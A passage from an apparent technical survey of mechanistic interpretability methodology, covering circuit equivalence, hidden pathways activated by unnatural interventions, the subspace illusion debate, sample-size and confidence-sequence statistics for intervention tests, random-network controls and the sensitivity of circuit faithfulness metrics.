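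The evidence on that last condition is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that varying the inputs for the same task led the search to return circuits with different components that did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that this could not explain its own conflicting results, because its circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test for equivalence in each case, for example by running one circuit in place of another.

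Some differences between explanations come only from the choice of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies hypotheses that match each concept to a block of coordinates. It proves that two kinds of change preserve all such hypotheses: applying any invertible function to the coordinates within a block, and moving coordinates to new positions while tracking which block they belong to. Any other change breaks at least one hypothesis.

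Suppose X1 and X2 are bits in separate blocks, and we describe them instead by Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2. This loses no information, but setting X1 to 0 now means setting Y1 to whatever value Y2 has. That is no longer a hard intervention, because it doesn't set Y1 to a constant. Recovering X1 also takes coordinates from both blocks. Two explanations related in this way are therefore different causal hypotheses, while two that differ only in the coordinates within a block are the same hypothesis.

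Researchers can also test whether two networks share an explanation without knowing what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, the method alters components of each network that don't matter for the task, producing variants with the same mechanism. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the activations are equally similar to both on average, and 0 if they are always more similar to those of the network's own variants.

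The researchers tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores averaged 0.43 for pairs of different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

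The method can't entirely avoid the problem of many explanations, because someone must first decide which components don't matter. Its definition of equivalence also requires a fixed level of description, since, according to the paper, a definition without one leads to absurd results.

### Certifying where rival models agree

A researcher with several surviving hypotheses may not need to choose between them if they all make the same predictions about the interventions of interest. Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a procedure for checking this:

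1. List all candidate causal models that fit the observations, and set a limit on how far an intervention may depart from the observed case.
2. Find an intervention within the limit on which two candidates disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was on the original list, all remaining candidates agree with it about every permitted intervention, including those nobody carried out. In the network with two equal inputs, the candidates might be "the output copies X1" and "the output copies X2". Setting X2 alone eliminates the second.

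Observations alone can't guarantee that a hypothesis is correct. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two hypotheses fit the observations but predict different results for some share of the permitted interventions, anyone who relies only on observations will, in the worst case, be wrong on average about at least half that share.

A small number of experiments can be enough to separate many rival explanations. When each experiment has a yes-or-no result, separating C groups of rivals takes at least log₂ C experiments in the worst case. If the 45,543 explanations of the XOR network all made different predictions, this minimum would be 16. Finding the right experiments may take much more computation, because deciding whether a separating intervention exists within the limit is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in all cases.

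On the coloured digits, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a classifier responded to. The researchers checked each certificate against every permitted intervention, and every certificate held when the correct model was among the candidates. They also tested networks that bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Some certificates for interventions on that unit were false, and the procedure did not flag them. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates.

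## What if an intervention puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself?

An intervention can leave a network with a combination of activations that no input produces. The resulting output is a real effect of the intervention, but it may be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary inputs, because the unusual state can switch on parts of the network that normally do nothing.

### Woodward's conditions

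Pearl's do(H = h) replaces one function and leaves the others alone. Real experiments often change more than one thing, so the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spelled out what a clean intervention requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives their four conditions on an intervention I that changes X to test its effect on Y:

- I alone determines the value of X.
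- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is also a cause of I.
- I leaves every other cause of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because they know they have taken something, and not because of the drug.

If X is an activation, overwriting it with a value chosen at random meets all four conditions. But researchers usually want to change a concept they think the activation represents, and then an edit can break any of the conditions. Adding a steering vector breaks the first, because the old value still has some influence. Copying a subject's whole vector from another sentence, to turn singular into plural, may also change the subject's gender. Gender can affect the next word without passing through number, which breaks the second and fourth.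 Strengthening the edit on each prompt until the answer changes breaks the third, because the prompt then affects both the edit and the answer.

None of the conditions requires X to take a value the network reaches by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "setting" interventions, which can give a variable any value, with accounts that allow only interventions that are possible in some meaningful sense. We can set any activation in a network to any value, so it is more useful to ask whether some input could produce the resulting state.

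### Zeros, means, samples, noise and scaling

Suppose two activations are both 4 on half of the inputs and both 6 on the other half. We take an input where both are 4 and edit only the first activation. We then measure the distance from its new value to the nearest value it takes naturally, and from the new pair to the nearest natural pair.

| Edit to the first activation | New pair | Distance, first activation alone | Distance, pair |
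|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Set to the mean | (5, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample from a random input | (4, 4) or (6, 4) | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Add noise (here a draw of 3) | (7, 4) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Multiply by 15 | (60, 4) | 54 | 54 |

Scaling moves the state furthest. The factor of 15 is realistic, since *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Resampling always gives the first activation a natural value, but half of the time this value conflicts with the second activation. The mean does well here, but it would do badly if the natural states formed a ring, because it would fall in the empty centre.

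Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model's performance. The replacement can remove information the model needed, which they call deletion, or insert information that is wrong for this input or conflicts with what other components carry, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the value with the constant that does the least harm, which they find by gradient descent. Every constant deletes all the information in the component, so any extra loss from using another constant must come from spoofing.

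They tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must find the right name in a sentence. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zeroing, 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling and 33.0 per cent of the loss from using the mean. Most of the importance the usual methods assigned to a typical component was therefore due to the inserted value. Values from a closely matched prompt did much better, presumably because matched prompts share most of their words and cause fewer conflicts. The best constant's loss was 88.9 per cent of the loss from using those values.

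*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing too aggressive, because a circuit had to include more components to keep working when the rest were set to zero. The best constant can also be a value that the component never takes, because the search for it only minimises the loss.

### Two natural states can make an unnatural one

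Swapping part of a vector can produce an unnatural state even when both inputs are ordinary. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the origin.

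Changing the coordinates doesn't help, because a disc looks the same from every angle. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid the problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others.

They also measured three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by distributed alignment search. They compared edited with natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

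### When does an unnatural state matter?

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect the computation the claim is about. The simplest case is a change that the next layer's weights map to zero. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. The same departure can be harmless to one claim and pernicious to another. For instance, a change that doesn't affect the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

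Their synthetic example shows how a hidden pathway can produce the expected result. Four activations feed three units, and the network answers "class A" if the units' sum is above 0:

- U1 = ReLU(0.75 h1 + 0.25 h2 + 0.5 h4 − 0.5)
- U2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- U3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

Each class has two natural states. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B state should change the answer to A.

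| State | U1 | U2 | U3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds both times, but in the first case it works only through U3, which is 0 on every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count that success as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

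Grant and colleagues point out that the answer no longer changes if we first move the edited state to the nearest mixture of class A states. But in this network, that test doesn't distinguish between the two successes. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, and its sum is 0, so moving the state also undoes the second success, which relied on U1, a unit that class A normally uses.

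A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In a version of the network with a third class, the first edited state gives the answer A in some contexts. In others it gives C, even though no natural state would give C in those contexts.

Grant and colleagues added a term to the loss that distributed alignment search minimises, to keep edited states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they use the high-level model to select natural states in which the variables already have the values the swap should produce. The term penalises the distance between the edited state and the average of these natural states. On the earlier task of checking whether a price lies between two limits, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance and left interchange intervention accuracy unchanged.

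In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues fitted the alignment using only a modified version of the term. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent for the usual loss. Alignments with smaller distances also transferred better to classes left out of the fitting, though accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each extra 0.01 of distance. The term penalises both harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues note that a hidden pathway may still be active after the distance is reduced.

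### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a hidden pathway that swaps of a learned direction are especially likely to activate. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), Y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3.

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input. Only the third carries the input to the output.

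Now we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the base state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This is what we would expect if the direction carried x, and it holds for every pair of inputs. But the third unit still has its old value of 1. The swap used the variation in the disconnected unit to change the dormant unit, which no input changes.

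Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, again on the task of finding the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names. They searched in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, and inside a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output.

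The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the three name mover heads don't read it.

| Location and swap | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
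| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward layer depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, while almost none of the effect in the residual stream did. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction isn't evidence that training put a variable there. They expect this pattern wherever an unused feed-forward layer lies between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

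### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how activations are distributed, and that the test of removing the disconnected part is unreliable. In the toy network, they apply this test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction keeps only 20 per cent of its effect.

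This calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap along the subspace requires. After rescaling, the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output lies along the same line. The toy network therefore still supports the narrower conclusion that the test can't always separate a good direction from a bad one.

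A deeper disagreement concerns which coordinates are meaningful. When x goes from 1 to 5, we can split the change in the output among three perpendicular directions:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes 4.
- (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4.
- (0, 0, 1) contributes 4.

We can say either that the third direction carries the signal while the first two cancel, or that the first carries it while the other two cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation makes their "illusory" direction look like the faithful one, but reply that in a real model the rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer with other components, which appear to do different jobs. They also find it implausible that every unused layer contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

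Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any variable. They add that the logit measure can be misleading, because if an edit lowers the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure gives a reduction of about 50 per cent although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that a component that supplies half of the required change is therefore important.

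Makelov and colleagues also reported the pattern for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In those experiments, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and this is a serious weakness. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness because it used separate test sentences.

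The two sides agree on where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the suspicious direction in GPT-2, but not the one in the toy network, which succeeds on every swap.

### What later work has added

At both locations in GPT-2, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole vector that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, they add up exactly. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the feed-forward layer, the whole vector removed −8 per cent and the learned direction removed 46.7 per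 cent, so if the effects roughly add, the remainder accounts for about −55 per cent.

The usual loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so the search tends to find directions whose effect is normally offset by another part of the state, which the intervention leaves unchanged. On movie reviews, a direction learned in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They also found learned directions with clear effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a method has isolated a variable more cleanly.

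Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen could disable it to see which of 1.4 million interventions depended on it.

They first tried measuring how far the edited activations were from natural ones. For each measure, they calculated the probability that a success through a planted pathway would score higher than a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

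Checking neurons downstream of the intervention worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A refinement that also compares combinations of neurons raised those lower scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but was no better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

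Distributed alignment search readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran it on the pronoun task with the more detectable kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes got most of their effect from those pathways. Liu and Chen had made the pathways strong by design, so this figure does not show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions it would normally find, and about 30 per cent of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement at the final token relied on such neurons. These figures exclude pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range.

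### Checks, and uses for unnatural states

Researchers can run several checks after a successful swap:

- Swap the whole state at the same place. If a learned direction has a much larger effect, report the surplus. A whole-state swap can also miss a real variable that works only together with another location, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also swapped pairs of locations.
- Search in the residual stream where possible. Inside a feed-forward layer, remove the part of the direction that the output weights cancel, rescale the rest and repeat the swap.
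- Limit later neurons to their natural ranges and see whether the effect survives.
- Repeat the experiment with another source of replacement values, such as a matched prompt instead of the mean.
- Make an equally large change somewhere else as a control.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes such a control. Patching one token position in Gemma 3 restored 24.3 per cent of the model's reported confidence in its answer. At the next position the figure was −1.4 per cent, although the activations before patching were equally close to the clean ones at both positions. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway could still start from the first position alone.

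Researchers can also choose edits that stay close to the network's natural states. If those states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore fits a surface to the natural activations and moves the network's state along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that estimates the distribution behind a series of numbers. Moving in a straight line tended to produce predictions that fitted none of the intended distributions, while following the curve kept the predictions much closer to them.

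Some questions still require unnatural states. To test a claim that a direction has no effect, we have to move the state along that direction, even if no input would move it that way. Someone who plans to steer a deployed model needs to know what it does in the steered states, whether or not they are natural. In the earlier network whose two neurons always agree, we can tell whether the output is H1 XOR H2 or H1 AND NOT H2 only by setting the neurons to different values.

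## How many interventions are enough, and compared with what?

Every score from an intervention experiment is an average over inputs and interventions that a researcher chose, so a different choice gives a different quantity. In Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, researchers therefore begin by specifying three things:

- a distribution over inputs, such as pairs of handwritten digits;
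- a distribution over interventions, such as swapping each neuron with probability 1/2;
- a score between 0 and 1 for each test, such as 1 if the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction and 0 if it doesn't.

If X is a random input, I a random intervention and Y(X, I) the resulting score, the quantity to estimate (the estimand) is θ = E[Y(X, I)], the average score over all the tests that the distributions of X and I could produce. Interchange intervention accuracy is one example. An experiment gives only the average over a finite sample of these tests.

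Filtering the inputs changes the estimand too. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps a pair of prompts only if the model answers both correctly, so its averages describe how the model works when it succeeds.

### Fixing the number of tests in advance

If the tests are independent and the researcher fixes their number n beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of θ. For a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and

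n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8,

so the researcher needs 738 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the network doesn't matter. The search for the carried 1 in models that write out their working ended with a test on 64 pairs, for which the margin is 17 percentage points.

Reusing examples doesn't create independent tests. A researcher with 1,000 examples can form about a million ordered pairs, but each example appears in about 2,000 of them. Hoeffding's bound for averages over such pairs gives the same margin as 500 independent tests, which is 6 percentage points instead of the 0.14 that a million independent tests would give.

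Researchers who scan the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and report the best one also need more tests, because a head can score well by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the heads, which raises the number of tests needed for each head from 738 to 1,732.

### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often check their results after 100 tests, again after 200, and stop when the score seems good enough. A confidence interval designed for a fixed sample size doesn't allow for this, because each check is another opportunity for the score to pass the threshold by luck. If each interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one interval misses it over ten equally spaced checks is about 19 per cent.

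A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that they all contain θ with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version applies Hoeffding's bound at every n with an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ, so the researcher can stop at any time, but the margin after 738 tests is 0.109 instead of 0.05.

Asiaee also uses a tighter construction based on betting, in which a gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that the average score is not m. Before each test, the gambler chooses a number λ, and a score of Y then multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y − m). If the average is m, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore reject any m for which the capital reaches 20.

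Suppose a hypothesis succeeds on every test and we want to rule out an accuracy of 0.9. With the largest bet Asiaee permits, λ = 1/2, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's gambler starts with a bet of zero and needs 64 tests. The table shows how many tests it takes to establish a minimum accuracy for a hypothesis that never fails.

| Method | At least 0.90 | At least 0.95 |
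|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, number fixed in advance | 185 | 738 |
| Hoeffding, checked continuously | 889 | 4,172 |
| Betting, checked continuously | 64 | 125 |

Betting does so well here because the scores never vary. When they vary more, it saves less.

After finding some failures, a researcher may want to try more interventions like them. This changes the measured accuracy. Suppose 10 per cent of swaps are of a kind that always fails and all others succeed. If half of the tests use the failing kind, the raw accuracy is 50 per cent instead of 90. To correct for this, we multiply each score by the intervention's original probability divided by its new one. Each success then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, which brings the estimate back to 90 per cent. In Asiaee's experiments, this strategy did not reduce the number of tests needed. Ordinary random sampling had the lowest median, both for showing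 that an accuracy was high and for showing that one was low.

### Results on digits and names

Asiaee applied the framework to a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The hypotheses were smaller networks with 256 units in the second hidden layer. Each test swapped each of these units between two images with probability p.

| How the layer was reduced | Accuracy, p = 0.5 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 | Tests to establish 0.90 at p = 0.1 (betting) |
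|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
| Merging neurons with learned linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Removing neurons at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

The same reduced network scores 0.69 or 0.99 depending on how much each test swaps. At p = 0.1, even a network with half of its neurons removed at random has a certified accuracy of at least 0.90, so reaching 0.90 isn't evidence that someone chose the right neurons.

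Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task that requires finding the right name. The sets recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the behaviour on average. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was about 7 percentage points with Hoeffding's bound and 0.5 with the betting method. The betting method needed only 102 tests to show that 13 heads recover at least 90 per cent of the behaviour, and 110 to show the same for three name mover heads alone.

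Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for this circuit, but the score caps recovery at 100 per cent, so it can't reveal heads that overshoot. Asiaee also points out that the framework makes the estimate reliable but can't establish that a hypothesis captures the right causal structure.

### Networks that can't contain the mechanism

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar control for neural networks, which is to repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights. With B copies, the p-value is

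(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The researchers tried this on probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random copies in any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random copies. Much of the information is already in the word embeddings (the vectors a model starts from) and survives random layers. The comparison therefore measures what training added, and a layer that shows no significant difference may still contain the information.

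The same test works for interventions. The flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained scored 100 per cent on language models with random weights. If 100 copies with random weights all scored 100 per cent, the p-value would be 101/101 = 1, however well the trained model scored.

Randomising all the weights is only one option. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, and each of these controls answers a different question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, and distinguishes four kinds of failure:

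- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or nobody corrected for testing many components.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the measurement concerns something other than the claim, as when a probe's accuracy serves as evidence that a network uses a concept.

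Larger samples reduce only estimation error. Comparing results with random controls reveals many mismatches. For misspecification, the paper recommends reporting how much error remains under the best explanation. If several explanations fit, researchers should report all of them.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, and four from trained transformers. There were three strict tests:

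- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit matters as little as connections added at random.

The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for finding the right name and for choosing a later year passed none. A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a fault, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

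They also compared the circuits with random ones. The name circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, presumably because most of the random circuits lacked essential connections. But about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections could be removed without much loss, as could about half of the year circuit's.

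Later work shows that circuits can easily beat random ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits did better than each of 100 random sets of the same size, although many of the 75 had different components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, adds a stricter check. On the name task, cutting the circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. But of the seven circuits small enough to test every subset, five contained a smaller subset that also worked.

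A fair comparison must also account for the search that found the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore repeats its entire selection procedure on data with exchanged labels, so that each comparison result is also the best of many. It notes that even a significant result doesn't show that the chosen set is minimal or unique.

### The replacement value is part of the question

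In its original evaluation, the circuit for finding the right name kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that other reasonable methods give the same circuit scores above 100 or below 0 per cent. Scores rose when the researchers replaced activations on individual connections instead of whole heads. They fell when the replacements came from one other prompt instead of an average, and when they covered every position in the text.

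The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or about 80 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 300 per cent, which average to 187.5 per cent.

Some of this sensitivity is harmless. Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts and worried that the circuit was right only on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that such extremes mostly occur where the model's effect is near zero, so dividing by it turns a small difference into a huge percentage.

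The choice of replacement value can determine whether a connection appears to matter. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x. One of its connections carries only each character's position. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, but setting it to zero destroys the computation. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. When the researchers used the same replacement method to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

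The choice of replacement still has a large effect in newer models. In *Circuit Condensation*, replacing activations with their mean gave two circuits for Python documentation an accuracy of 0.00, while one in another model kept 0.92. But some findings don't depend on the replacement. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to add 1 to every sum. Removing a set of attention heads made it return to ordinary addition on every test, whether they were replaced with zero, a mean, or a value specific to each prompt.

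### What more tests can't settle

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much discovered circuits change with the data. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each sample. On average, two circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections found in either. Changing two search settings on one task reduced the overlap to 9 per cent. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80 per cent across at least 100 samples.

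They also caution that unstable results don't prove that several explanations are equally good, since noise can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues confirmed that some of the instability was noise by showing that a better way of estimating each connection's importance made circuits from different samples of prompts more alike. But in GPT-2 small, circuits for two groups of sentence templates shared almost no connections, even though the task was the same. More prompts would make the average circuit more stable but wouldn't make those two circuits more alike.

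A narrow interval can hide differences between the ways of labelling the options. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pools 1.62 million trials for some of its results, and warns that its intervals describe sampling over trials, not this variation.

When explanations really are tied, we need a different kind of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* returns to the network in which A and B both copy the input bit X and the output is A OR B. A circuit can keep A, B or both, and any neuron outside it is set to 0. All three circuits give the right output on every input, so no number of ordinary prompts can distinguish them.

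Setting A or B to 1 can show the error in the circuit that omits that neuron, because the network then always outputs 1 while the circuit still outputs X. If X is a fair bit, the two outputs differ in half of such tests on average, so ten tests reveal the error with probability 99.9 per cent. In a larger network, a backup may be active only in some contexts, and nobody yet has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

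## Does a successful intervention show what a network represents?

When researchers write that a network "represents" a property, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. Suppose a small network reads a text and marks the words that start a sentence. In every test text, one of its activations, H, is 1 at the first word of each sentence and 0 at every other word.

| Claim | What it means here | Main evidence |
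|---|---|---|
| Decodability | A classifier can tell from H whether a word starts a sentence | A probe's accuracy on new text |
| Use | The network relies on this information to produce its output | The effect of removing or changing the information |
| Role | H behaves like the variable "starts a sentence" in a stated algorithm | Interchange interventions |
| Content | H is about sentence starts, so it is wrong if it is 1 at any other word | Disputed |

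### Decoding and use

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

Probes can still show how much information about a property is available in the activations. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) measures this as the uncertainty about the property without the activations, minus the uncertainty that remains with them. A probe's expected loss on new inputs can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. For example, if half of the sampled words start a sentence, the uncertainty without the activations is 1 bit. An expected loss of 0.2 bits then means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits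 of information about sentence starts.

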